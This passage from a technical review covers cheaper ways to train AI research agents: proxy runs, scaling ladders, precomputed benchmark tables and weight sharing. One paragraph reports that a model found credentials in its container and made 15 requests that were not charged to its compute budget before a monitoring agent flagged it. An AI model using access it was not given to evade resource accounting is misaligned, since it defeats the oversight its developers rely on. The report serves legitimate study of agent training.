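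Guo and colleagues measure the agent's regret, the distance between its best proposal and the best configuration, on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 1 (worst). For Qwen3-4B, average regret was 0.247 before training. Fine-tuning on successful trajectories reduced it to 0.144, and adding reinforcement learning reduced it to 0.035. Reinforcement learning alone reduced it only to 0.190. The GRPO part of the test also switches from exam questions in subjects such as chemistry and history to mathematics problems, so it doesn't isolate the effect of fidelity.

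Training an agent only on GRPO experiments whose best setting was the worst one in the test increased its regret, but the agent recovered quickly when the training data included some less misleading experiments. Adding fidelity levels can therefore help an agent detect a trend, but only if the low-fidelity experiments contain that trend.

### Choosing the fidelity

Unlike the environment of Guo and colleagues, some systems let the agent choose the fidelity, but they don't train the agent. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Experience Modeling for Autonomous Research*, prompt an agent to judge each idea from past results where it can, and otherwise to run a small pilot before committing to a full experiment. On 25 machine-learning topics, a language-model grader gave this system a score of 0.674, compared with 0.596 for the best earlier system. It also used 11% fewer tokens,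 although token use is a poor guide to GPU-hours.

Meng and colleagues give agents a visible budget of $500 per benchmark to divide among data, training and evaluation, and the agents can cancel runs early. The agent that spent the least, 6.5% of its budget, came last, but among the top four, spending more did not reliably lead to better results.

Two papers use reinforcement learning to train models to make related choices outside machine-learning research. *Openhagen Worlds* (2026) trains a language model in simulated laboratories where it must choose the size of a replication and pay for each measurement. *Explore or Confirm?* (2026) trains a small policy with PPO to divide a budget between testing new candidates and retesting old ones. The policy picked better candidates than five language models on artificial problems, but did worse than the best fixed rule on two protein datasets.

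To train this choice for machine-learning experiments, a developer could score the agent's final program at full scale and subtract a penalty for all the compute it used. With the numbers from successive halving, a three-unit pilot before an 81-unit run saves compute overall if it prevents more than one run in 27, provided that it doesn't reject good ideas. Rejected ideas never get a full-scale result, so the trainer would have to finish a few rejected runs, chosen at random, using up to 78 more units for each.

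Deducting compute from an agent's budget also gives the agent a reason to keep its use from being counted. Meng and colleagues stopped one run after Claude Opus 5 found credentials in its container and tested whether requests made with them would leave its budget unchanged. The requests did not reduce the budget, and the model had made 15 successful ones before a monitoring agent reported it.

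## Testing whether small-run results hold at full scale

A developer who trains an agent on small experiments assumes both that a method that wins in a proxy run also wins in the full run, and that an agent trained on tasks that need little compute does well on tasks that need much more. One assumption can be true when the other is false. For example, proxy runs might rank every method correctly, but an agent trained on them might still learn nothing about managing a week-long job.

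### What a proxy's correlation is worth

Suppose a developer can afford ten full runs. Testing ten methods and keeping the best gains 1.54 standard deviations on average over picking a method at random. If a proxy run costs a tenth as much, the same money tests 100 methods. The best of 100 is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, but the proxy finds it only imperfectly. If proxy scores have a correlation of r with full-scale scores, the expected gain is 2.51r. The proxy therefore breaks even when

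$$2.51\,r = 1.54, \qquad r \approx 0.61$$

This assumes that both sets of scores are normally distributed, that a full run measures a method's quality without error, and that the extra 90 methods are as good on average as the first ten. Reserving one full run to check the winner raises the break-even correlation only to 0.62.

The threshold depends on the budget as well as on the discount:

| Full runs the budget allows | Proxy 2 times cheaper | 10 times cheaper | 100 times cheaper |
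|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.65 |

A poor proxy is most useful when the budget allows very few full runs. Combining proxy runs with full runs is usually better still. When proxy and full-run results have a correlation of 0.61, spending half the budget on 50 proxy runs and half on full runs of the best five gains about 2.0 standard deviations, compared with 1.54 for either approach alone.

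When a proxy is used to train an agent, the trainer averages over many rewards instead of picking one winner. If the proxy's errors are random, ten times as many episodes make up for a correlation as low as 1/√10 (about 0.32). Errors that repeat, such as the bias of short runs towards recipes that start fast, don't average out. So even if two proxies have the same correlation, one can be a much better source of reward than the other. Repeating some proxy runs with new seeds shows how much of the error is random.

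### Choosing training data with small models

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) measured how well results from small models predict which pre-training data is best for a larger one. They prepared 25 data recipes that differ in their sources, filtering and removal of duplicates, and trained models of 14 sizes on each, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds. The project took about 820,000 H100-hours. For every pair of recipes, they checked whether the small-model results correctly predicted which recipe had the higher average score on ten multiple-choice benchmarks at 1 billion parameters.

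Models with 150 million parameters picked the right recipe in about 80% of pairs. For normally distributed scores, the share of correct pairs is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

so 80% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.81. Each model trained on 100 tokens per parameter, which makes the compute grow with the square of model size, and a 150-million run about 44 times cheaper than a full one. At that discount, the break-even correlation for a budget of ten full runs is 0.51, so this proxy is well worth using.

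The agreement varied a lot between benchmarks and also depended on the choice of score. Small models predicted the ranking on one set of easy science questions with a tiny fraction of the compute. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, only partly finished runs of the full-size models gave predictions clearly better than chance. On two programming benchmarks, the small models almost never succeeded, so their accuracy could not be used to compare the data. When Magnusson and colleagues instead measured the probability that the models gave to the correct answer, the share of correct pairs rose to 80%. The same change did not help on two mathematics benchmarks.

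These models used the same training settings for every recipe at a given size. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue instead that a recipe should be judged by its best tuned result, because developers tune the settings to the data before a large run. In one of their tests, a 125-million-parameter model did better when trained on one dataset than on a version with stricter removal of duplicates, but a slightly higher learning rate reversed the result.

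Across 23 recipes, they compared rankings from small models with rankings from larger models tuned separately for each recipe. At standard learning rates, the rank correlation was below 0.75, and on many individual kinds of text it was close to zero or negative. When they lowered the small models' learning rate to less than a third of the usual value for that size, it rose above 0.92. The reason is visible in a single training step. With learning rate η, the loss on held-out text changes by about

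$$-\eta\, g_{\text{val}} \cdot g + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\, g^{\top} H g$$

where g is the gradient on the training data, g_val the gradient on the held-out text, and H the curvature of the held-out loss. The first term measures how far training on this data also helps with the held-out text. The second depends more on the model and its settings, and it becomes negligible when η is tiny.

Using a tiny learning rate in small runs is an easy way to make them more reliable for choosing data, but a research agent can use it for only some of its proposals. Such runs can't test a new learning-rate schedule, and they are probably a poor test of a new optimiser. Wang and colleagues also tested the method only on models of up to 1 billion parameters, trained on each text once.

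Repeating training data adds another source of error when small runs are used to predict full-scale results. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026), models with 35 million parameters did better with 36 repetitions of a Wikipedia-derived dataset than with 24. At 80 million parameters the ranking reversed, and 24 repetitions did better by a sizeable 0.139 in loss.

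### Optimisers whose lead shrinks

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models, with ten alternatives on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. Some of the alternatives were reported to be up to twice as fast.

The researchers spent most of their effort tuning each optimiser fairly. They changed one setting at a time and kept any change that clearly helped, until no change did. They then retuned only the settings whose best values changed with scale, and fitted a formula to predict those values for the largest model. They defined an optimiser's speed-up as the amount of data AdamW would need to reach the same loss, divided by the amount the optimiser used.

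The best alternative optimizers were about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on the smallest models and 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion parameters. At that size, their lower loss no longer improved benchmark scores. Models trained with Muon, one of the best alternatives, averaged 67.0%, compared with 67.2% for AdamW. A curve fitted to the results predicts that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

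A reward based only on which optimiser wins would be correct throughout the measured range but, if that prediction holds, wrong at 7 billion parameters. A reward based on the size of the win in small runs would already be far too generous at 1.2 billion. An untuned baseline is a more immediate problem, because an agent that compares its inventions with one can earn high rewards without inventing anything useful. Wen and colleagues found that tuning only the learning rate of a widely copied AdamW recipe made training up to twice as fast, a larger gain than any new optimiser achieved over tuned AdamW.

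### Carrying settings from small models to large ones

Poor tuning may partly explain the shrinking lead. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, argue that earlier comparisons chose poor settings for the larger models. Tuning a very large model thoroughly takes too much compute, so developers need a rule for adjusting the settings they found on a small one, a method called hyperparameter transfer.

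The best-known rule is the maximal update parameterisation, or μP. AdamW changes each weight by roughly the learning rate, whatever the size of the gradient. In a layer with twice as many inputs, each output adds up twice as many of these changes, which mostly push it in the same direction, so it moves twice as far. Halving the learning rate cancels the effect. μP applies this reasoning to every layer. Other optimisers need different rules. With Muon, for example, the learning rate in the hidden layers can stay the same as the model gets wider.

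Qiu and colleagues combined μP with a second rule that reduces weight decay, a small shrinking of the weights at each step, in proportion to the model's width. The speed-up from Muon and two similar optimisers then stayed near 1.4 times as models grew from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. With unscaled settings, the speed-up disappeared quickly. How well a small-scale result predicts a large run can therefore depend on how the developer sets up the large run.

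This doesn't show that the lead lasts at 7 billion parameters, since neither study trained a model with more than 1.4 billion. The two studies also used different batch sizes, and Wen and colleagues tested much longer training. Hyperparameter transfer also has limits. μP did not work properly for SOAP, one of the optimisers tested, until Qiu and colleagues restricted it to fixed-size blocks of weights. They also warn that learning rates may need a further correction when width grows more than tenfold. An agent that invents a new optimiser has to derive a new rule for transferring its hyperparameters. Mistakes can waste a lot of compute because loss falls slowly as compute increases. Qiu and colleagues estimate that a 2% difference in loss can correspond to a 40% difference in the compute needed.

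Small models can also need extensive tuning before their results predict those of larger ones. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws (formulas that relate loss to model size and data) to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the predictions on models with up to 268 million. When they used the best of four or 16 configurations at each size, they saw no pattern. They saw a rough one with 64, but the formula didn't predict well until they used 256.

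Good configurations are rarer for small models. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random configurations came close to the best possible loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A 90% chance of finding at least one good configuration therefore requires about 28 random tries at the smaller size and seven at the larger. A research agent that runs its idea once on a tiny model is mostly testing whether its configuration happens to suit that model. Training a 4-million-parameter model takes less than an hour on one GPU, but 256 such runs could cost up to $755 at the H100 price used earlier, compared with about $10 for one of Si and colleagues' 25-minute experiments.

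### Scaling ladders

A scaling ladder tests each method at several increasing sizes and extrapolates the trend. Unlike a single small run, it can detect a method that does worse at small sizes but catches up at larger ones.

Suppose method A's loss is 0.05 lower than method B's at one unit of compute and 0.02 lower at ten units. If the gap keeps shrinking by 0.03 with each tenfold increase, B will lead by 0.04 at 1,000 units. But extrapolation magnifies measurement errors. The predicted gap is three times the second measurement minus twice the first, so if each measured gap has a random error of 0.01, the prediction has an error of √(3² + 2²) × 0.01, or 0.036, which is almost as large as B's predicted lead. Measuring the gap at more scales reduces the error but takes more compute.

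This may explain why ladders did no better than simple rankings in *DataDecide*. Magnusson and colleagues tried eight versions, most of which first predict the loss from compute and then the benchmark score from the loss. None predicted the better recipe more often than ranking the recipes at a single model size with the same compute, even though the recipes' curves often crossed. Lourie and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their own models, and recommend small experiments more for understanding how a method changes with scale than for predicting exact losses.

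A ladder of increasingly large runs can predict results at a much larger scale when only the scale changes. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) cites a case in which developers accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from runs with a thousandth of the compute. But it notes that the formulas fitted to such runs often stop holding when the mix of training data changes. A research agent may change the data, the architecture and the optimiser in one proposal, so a formula fitted to earlier proposals may not apply.

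Runs at the largest size account for most of the cost, as in OpenRSI's optimiser task, but leaving them out would remove the only direct evidence about that size.

Developers who already have many pairs of small-run and full-scale results can train a model to correct the small-run results. *Predictable Scaling* (2026) does this for systems that recommend content and predict clicks, and reports using 79 to 88% less compute. On the larger of its two systems, uncorrected small-run results missed the full-scale effect on clicks by about twice the normal variation between identical runs. The test on that system covered only seven new ideas.

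### Checking the proxy on the agent's own proposals

Published correlations between small-run and full-scale results usually come from candidates that people chose to be different from one another. An agent's proposals become more alike as training goes on, as they did in Si and colleagues' experiments, so a proxy that was good enough at the start can become too weak by the end. For example, suppose the correlation starts at 0.81, and the spread in the proposals' true quality then halves as the agent improves. If the proxy's error stays the same size, the correlation falls to 0.57.

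A developer can check whether proxy results hold at full scale by running a random sample of the agent's proposals at both scales. The sample should include proposals that did badly in the proxy run, because otherwise it will miss good ideas that the proxy rejects. With 25 proposals, a measured correlation of 0.8 between proxy and full-scale results has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.59 to 0.91. With ten, the interval is 0.34 to 0.95. If the full experiment is the 25-minute run, 25 runs cost about $250, so the check is worth repeating several times during training. On tasks where a run costs $17,000, 25 runs would cost $425,000.

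An agent may also fail to recheck its earlier conclusions when it moves to a larger scale. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, the agent began with image models of 5.8 million parameters, then moved to models of 22 million parameters and a dataset with ten times as many classes. It kept its old settings until a person told it to retest them. One of them, turning off a technique that blends pairs of training images, had improved accuracy by 0.68 points on the first dataset. On the second, turning the technique back on improved accuracy by 0.77 points. Since the dataset changed along with the model, size alone may not explain the reversal. A simple precaution is to record the scale and dataset used to test each finding, and to require a new test when either changes.

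### Alignment methods and behaviours that small models lack

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared methods for aligning language models with human preferences, measuring accuracy on school mathematics problems in models from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. At 1.5 billion parameters, models trained to imitate correct solutions scored 54.4%, while those trained with SimPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, scored 38.7%. At 7 billion the order reversed, with imitation scoring 76.4% and SimPO 85.8%.

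Much of this reversal comes from the answer format. A more lenient way of extracting the final number raises the 7-billion-parameter imitation model's score by 3.9 points and lowers the SimPO model's by 4.9, which shrinks SimPO's lead from 9.4 points to about 0.6. Training at 7 billion parameters also updated only a small set of added weights, although Li found that this made little difference at 3 billion. The safest conclusion is that SimPO's large disadvantage disappears at 7 billion. The study does not measure deception, sycophancy or any other safety problem.

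For those problems, a small model may not show the behaviour that the method is supposed to reduce. If the model never deceives anyone in the test, every proposed remedy scores the same and GRPO learns nothing from the group. Rare behaviour is almost as hard to work with. If a model misbehaves once in 1,000 answers, a test with 500 prompts will show no misbehaviour 61% of the time, so a reward that compares two remedies on such a test is mostly noise.

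We can't tell from capability benchmarks how often this happens for particular safety problems, but they give reason for caution. Lourie and colleagues cite earlier work in which as few as 39% of benchmark tasks improved predictably with scale. On some tasks, ability appeared suddenly, and on others, larger models did worse.

The programming benchmark results in *DataDecide* suggest that researchers could get a signal from a smaller model by measuring the probability it gives to a harmful answer, even if it never produces one. They should check this on a larger model before relying on it, since the same approach failed on the mathematics benchmarks. The probability may also be low because a small model can't write a convincing deception, in which case a remedy that lowers it further may do nothing for a more capable model.

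### From cheap tasks to expensive research

Training on a proxy may not prepare an agent for research that needs much more compute, even if the proxy ranks every method correctly. Agents trained on SandMLE's miniature competitions did win a few more medals on full-size ones. *ML-AutoResearch* (2026) reports that training on automatically generated machine-learning tasks improved models of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on research tasks with different code, goals and graders, and that the largest model gained the most. These results are good evidence that skills transfer between tasks, but weaker evidence that they transfer from short experiments to research that takes thousands of GPU-hours.

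In InnovationEval, Owen and Bye tested research at that scale by asking agents to match a technique recently invented by humans. The technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, trains a model to learn from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours, worth about $8,850 at the H100 price used earlier. Sol's method at first appeared to achieve 35% of the human technique's gain, but it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared the methods at similar training times and counted only the legitimate part of Sol's improvement, the figure fell to 15%. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement.

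Newer models had probably seen the human paper in training but still scored below its method, so coming up with the idea was not the only difficulty. GPT-6 Astra did best, with a method based on a partial reconstruction of the human technique. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement the technique but stopped after several experiments gave negative results.

Long or expensive experiments don't seem to be the main obstacle either. The Claude agents in *Athanor* used about as many GPU-hours and turned a raw model into one as good as the version its developer had released. That task could be done with known methods and public data. Zhou and colleagues found that their four agents settled on one recipe early and tested few alternatives. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* describes a similar divide. Its agents had six days and thousands of dollars of compute to work on the questions behind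 two unpublished papers. They completed all the engineering but made little progress on the questions. They also managed their resources poorly and were bad at abandoning approaches that weren't working. An agent gets little chance to practise either skill on jobs that last 14 seconds.

InnovationEval therefore shows that these models could not yet do this kind of research, but not whether training on cheap tasks helped. Owen and Bye tested finished models on a single invention and did not compare them with the same models before that training. The models could have fallen short even if the training had improved them a great deal.

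To measure transfer, a developer needs to test the same agent before and after training, with the same tools and budget. Giving each version four attempts at a task the size of InnovationEval would cost about $71,000. It is cheaper to start with tasks whose experiments take 15 seconds, three minutes and an hour, and see how the gain from training changes. If the gain has disappeared at one hour, there is little reason to pay for the larger test.

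## Looking results up in precomputed tables

Even a small experiment takes some GPU time, but a trainer can look up a stored result in milliseconds. A tabular benchmark stores results for every configuration in a fixed search space, the set of options that a search may choose from. Researchers built early tables of this kind for neural architecture search, which automates the choice of a neural network's structure. Its rewards, like those for research agents, came from training runs, and one early search used hundreds of thousands of GPU-hours.

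### Architecture search on 800 GPUs

In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Zoph and Le trained a small network, the controller, to design other networks. For an image classifier, the controller chose the number of filters in each layer and their height and width, one choice at a time. They then trained the resulting network, called a child, for 50 epochs (passes through the training data) on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. The reward was the cube of the child's accuracy on held-out photographs. Cubing widens the differences between good designs, so accuracies of 0.90 and 0.95 become rewards of 0.73 and 0.86. The controller learned through REINFORCE, with a running average of earlier accuracies as the baseline.

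Zoph and Le trained 12,800 networks, 800 at a time on 800 GPUs. After some further tuning, the best design had a test error of 3.65%. A comparable human design had an error of 3.74%, and another human design had 3.46%.

*Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2017) reports that the search took 28 days, or about 540,000 GPU-hours, while *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a survey of the field, reports two weeks. Each reward therefore took 21 to 42 GPU-hours.

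The 2017 project used 500 faster GPUs for four days, or 48,000 GPU-hours. (A footnote in the paper says 2,000 GPU-hours, but it should say GPU-days.) The controller designed only a cell, a small block of layers that the full network repeats many times. Zoph and colleagues searched for the cell on CIFAR-10, then stacked more copies of it to classify ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. The resulting network was 1.2 percentage points more accurate than the best human-designed one, so CIFAR-10 worked well as a proxy for ImageNet. Random search did only slightly worse than reinforcement learning, which they took as a sign that they had designed the search space well.

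### Every network in a small space

Few researchers had 500 GPUs, and those who did used different search spaces and training settings, so their methods were hard to compare. Ying, Klein and colleagues (2019) addressed both problems in *NAS-Bench-101* by training every network in one small search space and publishing the results.

All the networks share a skeleton and differ only in the cell, a graph with at most seven nodes and nine connections. Two nodes are the input and output, and each of the others performs one of three standard operations on the image. With 21 possible connections and three choices for each of five nodes, there are 2²¹ × 3⁵, or about 510 million, ways to describe a cell. Many of these are invalid or compute the same thing as another, which leaves about 423,000 different networks.

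Ying and colleagues trained each network for 4, 12, 36 and 108 epochs, with three random seeds at each length. These runs, about 5 million in total, took over 100 years of computing time on TPUs, Google's machine-learning chips. They ran each length separately so that the learning rate decayed fully in every run.

A query specifies a network and a number of epochs. The table picks one of the three runs at random and returns the accuracy on training, validation and test data, the training time in seconds, and the number of parameters. The random choice imitates the variation between real runs. A researcher can also simulate a search with a time limit by adding up the stored training times.

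Ying and colleagues used the table to run each of several search methods 500 times, which would have taken over 900 TPU-years without it. The best methods reached random search's final result about five times faster. One of them was regularised evolution, which mutates good networks and removes the oldest ones. Reinforcement learning also beat random search, but it improved more slowly than the best methods. A controller like the one from 2017 failed to learn, so the reported reinforcement learning results come from a simpler version that keeps a separate probability for each choice.

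Dong and Yang (2020) covered fewer networks on more datasets in *NAS-Bench-201*. Each cell has six connections with five options each, so there are 5⁶ = 15,625 possible cells. They trained a network for each cell on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a reduced version of ImageNet, and recorded the results after every epoch. *Optimal Transport Kernels for Sequential and Parallel Neural Architecture Search* (2020) lists training times of about 0.7, 1.4 and 4 GPU-hours per network on the three datasets, so training every network once on each dataset would take about 95,000 GPU-hours. With the table, a search by reinforcement learning takes 0.12 seconds. Researchers still use both tables, for example in *From Regression to Inference* (2026).

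### Fitting a model to a space too large to list

Most search spaces are far too large for a complete table. A surrogate benchmark is a model fitted to stored results that estimates the score of configurations nobody has run. In *Surrogate NAS Benchmarks*, Zela, Siems and colleagues (2020) built NAS-Bench-301, a surrogate benchmark for a popular space of about 10¹⁸ networks. They trained about 60,000 of these networks on CIFAR-10. Most came from ten search methods, so the data covers both ordinary networks and the good ones a search is likely to reach. They then fitted several kinds of model to predict accuracy from a network's structure, and another to predict training time.

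To measure the surrogate's accuracy, Zela and colleagues held back a tenth of the networks. The best model explained 89% of the variation in their accuracy. For ranking, they used Kendall's tau:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

The highest τ was 0.817, calculated after rounding the predictions to the nearest 0.1 percentage point. If there are no ties, the share of pairs in the right order is (1 + τ)/2, so this corresponds to about 91% of pairs.

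They also checked whether search methods behaved the same way on the surrogate as they did with real training. The methods ranked in roughly the same order on both, even when the surrogate's data left out the networks that the method being tested had found. The evidence from real training is limited to one search per method, because a single search took 115 GPU-days.

A fitted model can be more accurate than a real training run, because a single run includes luck and the model averages over many similar networks. Suppose luck shifts each run by about σ, and the model in effect averages n similar networks whose true accuracy differs from the target's by b. The typical error of the average is then

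$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{n} + b^2}$$

With σ = 0.3 percentage points, n = 9 and b = 0.1, the error is 0.14 points, less than half the 0.3-point error of a single run. If the nearest networks in the data are quite different and b is 0.5, the error is 0.51 points and a single run is more accurate.

Zela and colleagues tested this on NAS-Bench-101. They fitted a surrogate to one run of each network and compared its predictions with the average of the other two runs. On average, the surrogate was off by 0.34 percentage points and the single run by 0.45. The surrogate needed only about 21,500 networks, or 5% of the table, to match the single runs. In the larger space, two of three surrogates were more accurate than a single run and the third was less accurate. A table with enough repeats of each run would eventually match the surrogate's accuracy.

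### Sharing weights between candidates

Weight sharing avoids most of the training instead of storing its results. Pham, Guan and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing*, build one large network that contains every candidate as a part. The method, called ENAS, alternates between two steps:

1. The controller picks candidates, and the trainer updates their weights within the large network for one pass through the data.
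2. The weights stay fixed while the controller proposes more candidates. Each one's reward is its accuracy on a small batch of validation data, using the shared weights.

At the end, the trainer trains the best candidate from scratch. A search took under 16 hours on one GPU, over 1,000 times less than the 2017 search. The resulting network had a test error of 2.89%, compared with 2.65%.

Shared weights rank candidates poorly. In *Deeper Insights into Weight Sharing in Neural Architecture Search* (2020), Kendall's tau between the shared-weight ranking and the true one varied between 0.1 and 0.7 over the last ten epochs of a single search, which means that between 55% and 85% of pairs were in the right order. In *Fitting the Search Space of Weight-sharing NAS with Graph Convolutional Networks* (2020), training a network for another tenth of an epoch reversed the order of about 23% of pairs,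 even though it had already trained for 150 epochs. *SGAS* (2019) reports a tau of 0.16 for one version of DARTS, another weight-sharing method, and −0.29 for the other, which is worse than guessing.

In reinforcement learning, this means a candidate's reward depends partly on when the controller proposes it. Dong and Yang's table shows the effect on whole searches, giving the average test accuracy of the networks each method chose after searching on CIFAR-10.

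| Search method | Source of the score | CIFAR-10 | Reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Best network in the table | — | 94.37% | 47.31% |
| Regularised evolution | Separate training | 93.92% | 45.54% |
| REINFORCE | Separate training | 93.85% | 45.24% |
| Random search | Separate training | 93.70% | 44.57% |
| GDAS | Shared weights | 93.61% | 41.71% |
| Random search | Shared weights | 84.07% | 26.28% |
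| DARTS | Shared weights | 54.30% | 16.32% |
| ENAS | Shared weights | 53.89% | 14.84% |

DARTS selected a cell whose connections all pass their input through unchanged. Dong and Yang point out that they may not have found the best settings for every method, so the lowest scores may understate how well those methods can perform. But *Understanding Neural Architecture Search Techniques* (2019) cites studies in which weight-sharing searches did about as well as random search.

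Short separate training runs can also produce the wrong ranking of models. In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (2019), four language models ranked differently after 300 epochs of training than after up to 3,600 epochs.

### Scoring networks before they are trained

A zero-cost proxy scores a network without training it. It passes one small batch of data through the untrained network and measures, for example, how well the network separates different images. *NAS-Bench-Suite-Zero* (Krishnakumar, White and colleagues, 2022) tested 13 such proxies on 28 tasks. Computing one score took 2.6 seconds on average on an ordinary processor.

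Only a few of the scores worked well across most tasks. Almost all did well on NAS-Bench-201, where much of the earlier testing had taken place, but on some other tasks they all did poorly. One of the two best was the number of arithmetic operations the network performs. Several of the more elaborate scores did worse on average than counting parameters. If a trainer used such a score as a reward, the agent would probably learn to propose bigger networks.

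Zero-cost proxies are more useful as extra information. When Krishnakumar and colleagues added all 13 proxy scores to the surrogate models that some search methods use, the rank correlation of the predictions rose by up to 42%.

### How a table can mislead

A tabular benchmark can only score the networks its builders included. None of the networks in NAS-Bench-101 is a transformer, the design behind today's language models, so no search of it could discover one. Zela and colleagues accept that finding new kinds of network will require much larger search spaces, and propose surrogates to limit the computation such research needs.

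The scores are also close together. Most networks in NAS-Bench-101 are more than 90% accurate, and the best reaches 94.32%. On NAS-Bench-201, random search comes within 0.67 percentage points of the best network, and REINFORCE improves on random search by 0.15 points. Dong and Yang ran each of these searches 500 times, so the difference is real. But results varied by about 0.36 points from one search to the next, so if each method were run only once, random search would come out ahead nearly 40% of the time.

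Differences between network rankings after short and full training matter more as an agent improves, because the agent then chooses only among the best networks. Among the top 10% of networks in NAS-Bench-101, the rank correlation between accuracy after 36 epochs and after 108 is 0.365. Ying and colleagues think such low correlations explain why Hyperband, which stops training weak candidates early, did not speed up the search on their table.

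Random search looks strong partly because the spaces are small. A hundred random draws have a 63% chance of including a network from the top 1%. When scores fall in a narrow range, such a network is nearly as good as the best. But in the larger space of 10¹⁸ networks, random search failed to find one of the best even after tens of thousands of attempts. In another space of about 10²¹, its final error was one to two points higher than that of two other methods. A developer who tests an agent on a small table may therefore underestimate the value of training it.

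Ying and colleagues partly address this worry. They found that random search and two kinds of evolution ranked in the same order on a subset of 64,500 networks as on the full table, and Dong and Yang found a consistent order on their own table. But those comparisons are all between small spaces. Local search, which repeatedly moves to a slightly better neighbour, did well on small tables, but earlier researchers found that it did badly in the space of 10¹⁸ networks after 11.8 GPU-days. Zela and colleagues reproduced that result on their surrogate within seconds. They then ran the simulated search ten times longer, which the earlier researchers lacked the compute to do with real training, and it became one of the best methods. A longer real search confirmed this.

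Anyone can look up the best answer in a published table and design a method that favours it. Networks with residual connections, which carry a layer's input past it, do well in NAS-Bench-201, so a method with a built-in preference for them would score well there but perhaps not on other benchmarks. Dong and Yang therefore forbid special treatment of particular operations, and Ying and colleagues ask researchers to use the same settings as on other benchmarks. Zela and colleagues advise against using a surrogate to test a search method that relies on the same kind of model, since the two would probably make the same mistakes.

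A surrogate is least reliable where it has little data. When Zela and colleagues fitted one only to networks with at least 92% accuracy, it poorly predicted the accuracy of worse networks. Searching makes such errors more serious because it favors networks that the surrogate overrates. If 10,000 equally good networks have independent prediction errors of about 0.1 points, the one with the highest prediction will look almost 0.4 points better than it is. A developer can catch this by training the apparent winners and adding the results to the surrogate's data.

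### Tables for training language models

Results for language-model training are much scarcer, because each one takes more computing time. The 2,653 experiments that Wang and colleagues collected, whose computing times appear above, come from nine settings. Six involve pre-training, two involve further training in mathematics or programming, and one involves making a finished model run faster. Each record describes a change to a reference recipe and the resulting gain or loss. The collection took 171,862 H100-hours, yet no setting has more than 661 records.

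They used the collection to test how well a language model chooses experiments. The model sees 16 possible changes and selects three. Because the results of all 16 are already recorded, they can compute its regret, the gain it missed by not picking the best one. With models of 100 million parameters, running all 16 experiments would take about 286 H100-hours, or $840 at the H100 price used earlier. Letting the language model read records of earlier experiments in the same setting reduced its regret by 58% on average.

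Magnusson and colleagues trained models of 14 sizes on 25 data recipes. Their results could also serve as a table, but an agent would soon have tried all 25 recipes. Guo and colleagues trained their agent in an environment that already relies on stored results.

A developer could also build a surrogate for a fixed menu of changes to a training recipe. Zela and colleagues' surrogates became more accurate than single training runs after about 4,000 networks in one space and 21,500 in another. With the 25-minute experiments of Si and colleagues, that many runs would cost between $39,000 and $211,000, compared with $86,000 for their one reinforcement-learning run on that task. The surrogate could then be used for any number of later reinforcement-learning runs, if language-model recipes are as predictable as image networks.

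Stored results may not apply to a different starting recipe. Wang and colleagues predicted each change's effect from the most similar recorded changes. Within one setting this usually worked fairly well, but across five pre-training settings the average rank correlation was only 0.36. In one case, the method predicted that a variant of the optimiser Muon would help because similar variants had mostly helped elsewhere, but the target recipe already used Muon and the change made the recipe worse.

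### Agents that write free-form code

An agent that writes its own programs can produce far more of them than any table could hold. One substitute is to look up the most similar program and use its result. *MLE-World* (Ko, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 497,056 logged programs for 17 Kaggle tasks. The output of the nearest logged program matched the new program's real output only 28% of the time, compared with 78% for a language model trained on the same logs. The nearest program's validation score was within 5% of the right value 55.6% of the time, barely better than the 55.2% for a baseline that ignored the program and used only the task's typical result.

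Architecture tables don't have this problem because small changes to an architecture usually have small effects. In NAS-Bench-101, networks up to about six edits apart have related accuracies. By contrast, one wrong character in a Python script can make a working program crash.

Tables could still help train an agent to choose settings and divide a budget among experiments, as long as it picks from a fixed list of options. But the agent might memorise the answers. If it made 2.4 million queries during training, the number of 15-second experiments in the earlier budget example, it would look up each network in NAS-Bench-201 about 150 times on average. A language model may also have read about the best networks before this training began. The developer should test the agent on search spaces and datasets it has never seen, and could rename the options in each episode.

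Random error is harder to remove from a precomputed table than from live experiments, where a program that scores well by chance will probably score lower when it is run again. If the table stores only one run per configuration, a configuration with a lucky score returns that score every time, and the agent learns to prefer it. Averaging three stored runs still leaves 58% of a single run's random error, and querying the table more often doesn't reduce it.

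The same applies if a trainer stores results during training on free-form code to avoid running identical programs twice. This could save a lot of computation late in training, when proposals become similar, as they did in Si and colleagues' experiments. The trainer should run a frequently proposed program several times and pick one of the stored results at random for each new copy, as NAS-Bench-101 does.

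## Predicting results with a learned model

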